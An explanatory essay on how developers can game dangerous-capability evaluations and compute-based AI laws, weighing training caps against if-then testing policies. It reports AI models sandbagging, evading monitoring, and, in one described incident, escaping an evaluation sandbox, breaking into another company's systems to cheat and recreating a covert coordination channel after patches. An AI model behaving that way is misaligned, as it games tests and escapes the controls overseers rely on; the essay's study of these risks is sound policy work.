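# How AI developers can game dangerous-capability evaluations and legal capability limits

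## What the two instruments are and what counts as gaming

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. Developers of the most capable systems, which regulators call frontier models, run these tests before release, sometimes alongside a government institute, a non-profit or a paid auditor. Legal capability limits are laws that forbid a model, or attach duties to it, because of what it can do or a proxy for what it can do. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Governments began to regulate by training compute in October 2023, when a US executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).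 The European Union and several American states followed.

Both instruments are meant to ensure that safeguards protect the public from dangerous models, and both rely heavily on information that only the developer has. A developer can therefore satisfy the wording of a test or a rule while defeating its purpose. Gaming in this sense ranges from lawful choices about training and testing to fraud.

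### From a test to a decision

An evaluation ends in a decision to release a model, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act puts the later part of that process into law. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which gave the RAISE Act its present text, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines thresholds of dangerous capability, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards based on the results, reviews the assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy, and uses third parties. The Act leaves the earlier choices to the developer: which version to test, how hard to try to draw out its capabilities, which tasks to set, and how to score them. A developer could use any of these choices to game the evaluation, though this follows from how the process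 works and does not prove that any particular company has done so.

Evaluation results depend on which version of a model is tested. Developers commonly train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, so testing that version measures its refusals as well as its abilities, and a user who gets around the refusals can use those abilities. A developer can game the evaluation by testing an early or heavily restricted version and then releasing a stronger one. The RAISE Act requires new disclosures when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework sets how much modification is enough.

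The next choice is how much effort to put into elicitation, the attempt to bring out the best that a model can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that performance varies a good deal with prompts, tools, time, the user's expertise and the software scaffold that lets a model plan and act. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Repetition alone can also raise the chance of success. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A developer that allows one try, with a bare prompt and no tools, will report 10%, but an attacker who can check the result and start again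 has a chance closer to 65%.

The choice of task matters as much as effort. CSIS argues that an evaluation should start from a specified harm and a specified actor, and measure what the model adds to the tools that actor already has. It reports two biology results that show how much the outcome can depend on the task. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The studies may differ in other ways too, and both are informative, but a developer that wanted reassurance could repeat only the laboratory trial. A developer games this step by choosing a task that the model is likely to fail for reasons that have little to do with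 the threat.

Developers have similar freedom in scoring. If a model completes each stage of a ten-stage cyberattack nine times out of ten, an evaluator who scores each stage separately will record 90%, while one who gives credit only for finishing the whole attack unaided will record 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The stricter score is fair if the concern is a fully autonomous attack, but it understates the risk from a moderately skilled criminal who can step in when the model gets stuck. A developer can also lower the score by counting refusals as inability.

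In New York, the developer decides what score is too high. It can game this threshold by wording it so loosely, or setting it so high, that no result clearly crosses it. It can also change the threshold once the results are in. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the Act's transparency section sets no standard for the justification.

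The developer must then publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that it explains the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keeps the full text for five years. Because only a summary is required, the developer can report the result from the bare prompt and omit the one from the run with tools. This kind of gaming can become illegal, because the RAISE Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

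Even a test result that crosses the threshold has little effect until the developer acts on it. The developer can adopt a safeguard that satisfies its framework on paper but does little in practice, or it can avoid calling a release a "deployment". New York's definition of deployment excludes giving a third party access to a model for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research to that exception. A company could describe a broad early release as a testing programme, and a regulator would then have to argue about its primary purpose.

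### Why a low score is worth having

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks because they publish them in launch announcements and customers use them to compare rival models. The usual suspicion is that a developer trained its model on the test questions. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer has an incentive to get a low score, which lets it release the model on schedule with light safeguards, while a high score brings delay, security costs and restrictions on who may use the model.

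This changes how a developer can cheat. Inflating a score takes a deliberate act that may leave traces, such as test questions in the training data, while deflating one may only require stopping early. A team that runs out of time before trying the model with proper tools gets the same low score as a team whose managers told it not to bother, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell either case from a model that lacks the ability. Errors are also more likely to go unfixed, because a developer has a strong commercial reason to find a bug that lowers its model's score on a coding benchmark, but finding one that lowers the score on a bioweapons test only brings it trouble.

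The incentive is weaker in some fields, such as cybersecurity. Developers can sell cyber capability because finding flaws in software also helps defenders repair them, and CSIS lists defensive tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A developer may therefore want the same model to show strong cyber results to customers but weak ones under its safety framework.

### Three kinds of legal limit

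A legislature can ban the release of any model that can do a given thing. It can set a threshold, such as an amount of training compute, and attach duties to every developer above it. Or it can require developers to test their models and make the consequences depend on the results. Under a ban, a developer has a motive to dispute what its model can do. Under a threshold, it has a motive to stay just below the limit or to change how it counts. A testing requirement can be gamed in every way the evaluations themselves can.

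Compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and regulators can understand it. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, and 10²⁵ would take about 1,000. Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. They call it "an imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, then use capability evaluations to help decide which safeguards each model needs.

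The main enacted laws mostly follow that pattern. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
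|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework (large developers); report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days |
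| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish and follow a framework, and summarise risk assessments at or before release (large developers); report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit of compliance (large developers) |

The laws take effect at different times. The European duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It requires large developers to file a yearly disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, and to have the framework and audit from 1 January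 2028. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) highlights New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days.

The laws use similar wording but impose different duties. The EU Act directly requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. New York and Illinois require large developers to describe how they test, and then to do what they described. Auditors in Illinois check whether the developer has complied with the framework section of the state's Act, and need not measure what the model can do. So the two instruments overlap in practice. Whether the law covers a developer depends on a number in the statute, while what happens to the model depends on an evaluation, which in these two states the developer largely designs.

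### Whether any law bans a capability

None of the four laws forbids a general-purpose model for its capability alone. Two American measures came closer to doing so. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). New York enacted a prohibition. The entry for 19 December 2025 in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* describes an act that bars deployments that pose a risk of critical harm. Critical harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review.

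Governor Hochul had complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the Act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the original article with transparency and reporting duties that contain no such prohibition.

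Even these measures targeted unreasonable risk, which depends on safeguards as well as ability. They would also have depended on testing. The original New York bill, in the New York State Senate's text, would have required developers to describe in detail how they would evaluate whether a model posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that gamed that evaluation would have done much of what it needed to game the ban.

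The closest existing law to a capability ban is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds to the AI Act a prohibition on systems that generate realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026. Although the text mentions "capabilities", it bans certain purposes and inadequate safeguards rather than the capability itself. It stops a provider from marketing a system in only two situations. The first is when producing such material is the system's intended purpose. The second is when the system's design, training, capabilities or features make that output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse. A provider whose image model could produce the material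 may therefore sell the model if its safeguards reliably stop that output. A recital adds that the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the underlying technical capability.

Illinois has one provision that takes the form of a ban. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid the fee. A developer can meet both conditions regardless of how dangerous its model is.

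### Where gaming begins

A low score, or a training run that stays below a compute threshold, is not by itself evidence of gaming. If a developer filters virology papers out of its training data and the model learns less virology, the score falls because the model is less dangerous. Training the model to refuse virology questions only when they resemble the test also lowers the score, but leaves the model as dangerous as before. Similarly, staying under 10²⁶ operations serves the law's purpose if the developer does so by building a weaker model, but defeats it if the model is as capable as those above the threshold. Heim and Koessler would hesitate to call every such case circumvention, because they regard gradual gains in algorithmic efficiency as ordinary technical progress.

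Lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is legal, from evasion, which is not. Much of the conduct that matters here falls between the two. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law, goes against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. A voluntary evaluation has no statute behind it, but it does have a stated purpose, and a developer can defeat that purpose while keeping its paperwork in order. A hurried test and a rigged one can leave identical records, so it is often easier to show that a test failed its purpose than that anyone meant it to.

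### The developer and the model

Models can also behave strategically in tests, and experiments on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) are relevant to how much to trust a low score. This is separate from gaming by the company. CSIS makes a related distinction between dangerous capability, which is what a model enables someone to do, and misalignment, which is a failure to behave as its developers and users intend.

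Both were present in an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated environment, broke into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them to cheat. Cheating of this kind raises a score, so it would not help a developer hoping for a low result, and nothing in CSIS's account suggests that OpenAI arranged it. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits some weeks earlier. OpenAI patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, and within days agents had recreated the channel. That looks more like a failure of oversight than gaming, but OpenAI did carry on after a warning that its tests might not be measuring what they should.

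A developer is responsible for a model's underperformance if it trains the model to do badly on anything that resembles a test. It is also responsible if it notices an unexplained gap between the model's performance on tests and in ordinary use and reports the lower figure, or if it has good reason to suspect such a gap and chooses not to investigate. The last case is the hardest to prove because it may leave no record.

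New York and Illinois address deception by developers and deception by models in separate clauses. A developer's misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. A model's deception of its developer is a critical safety incident if the model uses it to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident within 72 hours. Deception that arises in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. Neither state's definition makes clear whether a model that quietly does badly on a capability test has subverted monitoring, and a developer that benefits from the low score has little reason to raise the question.

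## The case for legal limits

Some campaigners and researchers want governments to ban the most dangerous AI systems, and think that better evaluations could not replace a ban. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every cognitive task, which they think could cause human extinction. They object that developers can game evaluations, and that regulation based on testing lets development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

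### Evaluations without consequences

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says he originated the Direct Institutional Plan, the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence. By his count, the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 backed its campaign. In a later post on the forum LessWrong, he argues that evaluations do more harm than good and deserve no further investment.

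Alfour starts from the premise that a test result makes nobody safer unless someone withholds or changes the model because of it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models, has published an account of how its work should reduce risk, which assumes that regulations will require independent audits and action after a worrying result. Alfour replies that no such regulation exists. He also believes that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. He thinks the money and talent that go into testing would do more good if they were used to persuade legislators to act.

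Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, similarly argues in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* that too few people know enough about frontier AI to interpret test results on their own. She says findings therefore "have to come with recommendations and policies and enforcement attached". Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts track what models can do, which is useful but does not restrain a developer.

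Alfour's other main complaint is that evaluations put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Leading experts have warned of extinction, yet they disagree about how likely it is, when it might happen and how to make advanced systems safe. Given this, he argues that before a company continues its research, it should have to prove that the research will not kill everyone. Evaluations reverse this burden by letting the company proceed unless an outsider finds a problem. Finding no problem does little to show that a system is safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges when it writes of its own tests that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'".

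A weak test also helps a developer when the burden of proof is on others, because it may release a model unless somebody finds a danger. If the developer had to demonstrate safety before proceeding, a weak test should not be enough, provided that the regulator rejects poor evidence. Alfour doubts that outside evaluators can make up for the present arrangement, since developers decide whether and when evaluators see a model and what they may disclose.

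Several readers disputed Alfour's account of the law. One listed the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among existing regulations, and another pointed out that the EU's code of practice calls for external evaluations of models with systemic risk. Alfour's reply to the first reader dealt with other points. His claim that there is no such regulation is wrong, given the duties the EU Act imposes. A narrower version of his complaint holds in New York and Illinois, where large developers write their own frameworks and so largely choose in advance what consequences a bad result will have.

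Other readers thought that evaluations make regulation easier to pass. Legislators find it hard to impose a requirement that nobody knows how to carry out, but if competent evaluators already exist, a law only has to make their work compulsory. One reader compared this with American drug regulation. The United States began requiring manufacturers to prove both safety and efficacy in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, and earlier laws had made this possible. The comparison supports Alfour on one point, because the government placed the burden of proof on the manufacturer. But manufacturers could meet that burden because drug trials can produce good evidence of safety, and it is doubtful whether any test of a frontier model can do the same.

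### What a test cannot show

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, so they set only a lower bound on what it can do. Both authors were then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used the wrong prompts, tools or further training. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance.

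Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When researchers on Google's Project Naptime gave the same model a better software scaffold, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

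A developer that had stopped after the first run could truthfully have reported 5%. The asymmetry therefore favours a developer who wants a low result, because others can refute that result only by demonstrating the missing capability, and they often lack the access needed to do that.

Better elicitation narrows the gap between a model's measured and actual abilities but doesn't close it. Barnett and Thiergart say future models may need less scaffolding, which would make their abilities easier to find, but they call this prediction very uncertain. Models can also learn from material that a user supplies during a task. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack might therefore pick up the missing skill while carrying it out, and separate tests of each component would not reveal this.

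The argument is weaker for misuse by people. Evaluators only need to find what an attacker could find, and they can have advantages over the attacker, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that evaluations could assess misuse in principle, if evaluators kept those advantages and nobody stole the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). They expected evaluators to outperform amateurs but not necessarily governments, and they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 would miss important threats.

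They are more pessimistic about a model that pursues aims of its own. Such a model might use abilities that human evaluators had failed to draw out, or deliberately do badly when it recognised a test. Further training can sometimes make a model reveal its abilities, but only where people can supply examples of success, which they cannot do for attacks that humans have not yet invented.

Experts disagree about how reliable more recent tests are. In 2026, Redwood Research, which studies how to contain untrustworthy AI systems, published a post arguing that assessments of whether frontier models behave as intended are less reliable than developers claim. According to the post, existing tests for covert capabilities are weak because models probably recognise them and evaluators may not have drawn out the models' full abilities. The post also reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, broadly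 agrees with the companies that current assessments are reliable, but is less certain.

Timing is another difficulty. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" abilities first and add safeguards before the dangerous ones appear. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the dangerous abilities may appear before the next test, or that a single improvement may produce both kinds at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". An evaluation before release also comes too late if the model could escape control during training or internal use.

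Barnett and Thiergart still support evaluations. They recommend independent audits with the same access to models that the developer has, and conservative red lines that would halt development until the developer could make a principled case for safety. They also warn that once a model crosses such a line, the developer may be under pressure to find a quick, incomplete fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too immature to justify stopping. The same weakness in the tests that can produce low scores would then give the developer grounds to dismiss a high one.

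### A limit set before training

A legal limit on the size of training runs would apply before a dangerous model existed. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that governments prohibit development above 10²⁴ operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT at the time. Companies below that cap but above a second, lower threshold would have to give affirmative evidence of safety. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) turned the idea into a draft moratorium, with principles taken from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

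Two public appeals in 2025 gave prohibition wider backing, though neither amounts to a rule that an inspector could apply. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Later that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

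Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one. They belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, and Barnett is among them. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped training, tracked AI chips and restricted research that advances towards superintelligence. The draft sets these limits on training:

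| Training run | Treatment under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report with all code and data; approved techniques only; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited, unless the coalition grants an exemption |

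The cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and those laws permit training above their thresholds. Many existing models were trained with more compute than the cap allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not change them substantially through further training.

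Much of the draft is designed to prevent gaming. A developer could not lower its count by using less precise arithmetic, because the draft counts either the raw total or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as further training, so developers do not get a fresh allowance for old models. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in declared facilities open to inspection. This would make a prohibited run on undeclared hardware very slow. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

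Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities beforehand. The draft also bans superintelligence by name, defining it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption gives legal form to the reversal of the burden of proof that Alfour wants. A developer cannot escape the limit with a low evaluation score, because the score does not affect whether it broke the rule.

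Arms control offers some precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps like this avoid disputes over qualitative wording. They acknowledge that the precedent shows only that governments can agree to such a cap, not that a cap on AI capabilities would work.

### Whether a limit can do without tests

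One objection is that a ban on a capability needs a test to apply it, so it inherits every weakness of evaluations. This is a strong objection to a law that forbids, for example, any model able to help design a biological weapon. The developer would dispute the test result, and Barnett and Thiergart's argument implies that a regulator could never be sure a model was below the legal limit.

A compute cap removes the need to test each model, but someone still has to choose the number. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations partly because they expect models of that size to be safe with current algorithms, based on how existing models have behaved. Their agreement also provides for evaluating models between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to see whether the thresholds need to change. A developer has less opportunity to game these tests because no single result decides whether its model is lawful.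 A whole class of models may still have abilities that nobody has found, and a low cap is meant to leave a margin for that.

The exemptions bring back some discretion. The coalition's technical body could permit larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A developer would have a reason to present a general-purpose model as a medical one, and officials would have to examine what the model could do.

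Compute also becomes a worse proxy for capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today while staying under a cap of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, which they call controversial and normally a bad idea. Enforcement would then depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as well as counting chips.

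The cap would do less to reduce the nearer dangers that many evaluations test for. The agreement allows continued use of existing models, so a criminal could still use one that already helps with cyberattacks, and someone would still have to find out how much it helps. Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluations can be most informative about misuse. Their argument is therefore strongest for limiting future systems that might act on their own, and gives less reason to replace evaluations of models already in use.

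Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice beneficial uses of AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think it is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks tests would give enough warning, has much less reason to accept a cap on training below the scale companies already use. Scher and colleagues also wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement did not exist, and they proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

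## The case for evaluations

Supporters of evaluations would rather test what each model can do and base its safeguards on the results than cap training compute. A cap stops every large model, including harmless ones, and does nothing about small models that turn out to be dangerous. Many supporters also want binding law, but they think legislators should wait until the tests are good enough to write into statute.

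### If-then commitments

Most policies of this kind are if-then commitments. If a model has a stated dangerous capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place, and it delays deployment or further development until it does. METR and its advisers formulated the idea in early 2023, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), a talk by METR's policy director. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR, sets out a detailed example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

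Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the commitment a tripwire. In his example, it is the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and suggests that a chance above 10% would count as substantial. A developer whose model had this ability could deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and would have to store the model's weights so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

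The ideal test would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Nobody could run that experiment, so evaluators approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute for the pathogen or, more often, ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. If it does well, the evaluator only learns that a harder test is needed. Because any test can miss an ability, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards once the model appears to be near the tripwire.

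Painter likes this arrangement because people can accept it without agreeing on how fast AI will advance. If the dangerous capability never appears, as sceptics expect, the developer has spent little beyond the cost of testing. If it does appear, the developer has already decided what to do. He also says that companies with such policies hire more people for security and safety, because managers can see that missing safeguards might delay a product. Sceptics have less reason to accept a compute cap, since it restricts large models whether or not they prove dangerous.

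The bargain only works if the tests can show who is right. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, it said that its biology results had fallen into a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had already adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, which is how a buffer should work, but another company could have used the same results to justify waiting.

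### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

The case for testing capabilities is stronger if compute is a bad guide to them. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that it is. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects thresholds, as governments have written them, to fail.

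Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best scores from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes such gains to better data, better training methods and techniques that add little or no training compute, such as letting a model use tools or look things up. These comparisons show that a rule of thumb about scale can quickly go out of date, but they are weaker evidence about compute than about size, because training a small model on enough data can take a lot of compute.

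Hooker also objects that no government has justified its compute threshold. Doing so would require predicting the scale at which dangerous abilities appear, and researchers have a poor record of predicting particular abilities from scale. The American executive order of 2023 set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM used six times that amount, yet in Hooker's view such models did not appear clearly riskier than earlier ones. Models that cover many languages also tend to need more compute, and biology models less, so a single threshold may burden a translation tool and miss a specialised model that deserves more attention.

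A compute count also does not distinguish a model that has had safety training from one that has not. Some capability tests have the same weakness. An evaluator who removes a model's refusals to find out what it can do might give both models the same score. Regulators would still need to assess the safeguards separately.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, together with an index that combines several measures of performance. The threshold would pick out the top few per cent of models every year, whether none were dangerous or most were. Information about danger would have to come from the index, and compiling the index requires testing the models.

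### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute only as a first filter, reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They agree that capabilities are a better guide to risk, but argue that capability tests are a poor way to decide which models deserve attention, because they are harder to carry out and need a model to test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check a compute figure without learning confidential details about the model. A regulator could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold and let the developer drop them if they prove unnecessary.

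*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. On this view, a flat ban above 10²⁴ operations, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, uses compute to make a decision that should be based on capability tests.

A filter can still miss a dangerous small model. Heim and Koessler accept this and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently used the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. That is a reasonable answer for the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, but not for the cheaper models that match it a year or two later. By then a regulator should know what to look for, if somebody tested the first model properly.

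The threshold also needs regular revision, and Heim and Koessler point out that the right direction is not obvious. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that the models above it are harmless, or a growing number of small developers subject to it, is a reason to raise it. Revision need not be slow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute limits, notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

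The same paper rejects evaluations as the main trigger because they cannot cover every risk. This is a serious problem with relying on tests alone, since biology and cybersecurity tests will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. A compute threshold at least brings the model to a regulator's attention. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until public agencies can evaluate AI risks well. The better case for evaluations therefore keeps a numerical threshold in the statute to select models and uses a test to decide about each one.

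### What depends on the result

There is also an argument for keeping the consequences of a test small. A developer whose release is not at risk has little reason to distort the result and some reason to share the model with outside testers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes these testers as constructive partners who can, for example, tell a developer which attacks get past its safeguards. Once a bad result can block a release, the same openness could cost the developer months of sales, which gives it a reason to offer testers a weaker model, less time or no access.

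This is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Hooker quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure is useful because it usually moves with the thing people care about. When a reward depends on the measure, people look for the easiest way to change it, which may leave the thing itself unchanged. A low score on a weapons test is decent evidence that a model lacks the ability if the developer tried hard to get a high score, but much weaker evidence if the developer needed a low score to launch.

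Hooker applies Goodhart's law to compute counts, and it affects test scores too, though perhaps not equally. Heim and Koessler argue that, with a given architecture and training algorithm, using less compute generally makes a model less capable. A developer that uses less compute to get under a limit therefore gives up some of the ability that worried the legislature, but it can lower a test score without making the model any less capable. If both measures had equally large consequences, the test score would probably be easier to distort.

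A simple calculation shows how the incentive changes. Let *L* be what an honest bad result would cost the developer, *c* the cost of distorting the test, *p* the chance that someone finds out, and *F* the penalty if they do, on top of *L*. Distortion pays when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *pF*.

If the test is only advisory, the cost of a bad result, *L*, is close to zero and cheating is not worthwhile. Suppose a blocked release costs the developer $100 million, distorting the result costs $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10%. The developer then gains from distortion unless the penalty exceeds $890 million. If the chance of discovery rises to 50%, a penalty above $98 million is enough to deter it. Raising the cost of a bad result therefore does not always lead to more gaming, because a law can also raise the chance of discovery and the penalty.

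The argument also counts against if-then commitments. The more seriously a developer takes its commitment, the more it has to lose from a bad result, even if no law applies. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher capability levels in a way that made compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Painter worries that models will become capable of all the harms that companies test for while developers make "half-spirited efforts" to show otherwise.

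Evidence could show whether the effect is large. If the argument is right, a developer's reported scores should fall further below those of an independent tester with full access once the results start to trigger costly safeguards. Scores might also cluster just below the thresholds, and developers might give outside testers less time or weaker versions of the models. If the gap didn't grow and developers voluntarily gave testers as much access as before, the argument would be wrong or the effect too small to matter. A fair comparison would have to use the same models and account for laws that require access, because access required by law doesn't show that a developer is willing to give it.

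Cooperation has continued so far. METR lists reviews of parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, and an exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. But nothing in METR's descriptions suggests that either could block a release, so they are the kind of low-stakes work that developers would welcome, according to the argument.

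### Tests that a developer can ignore

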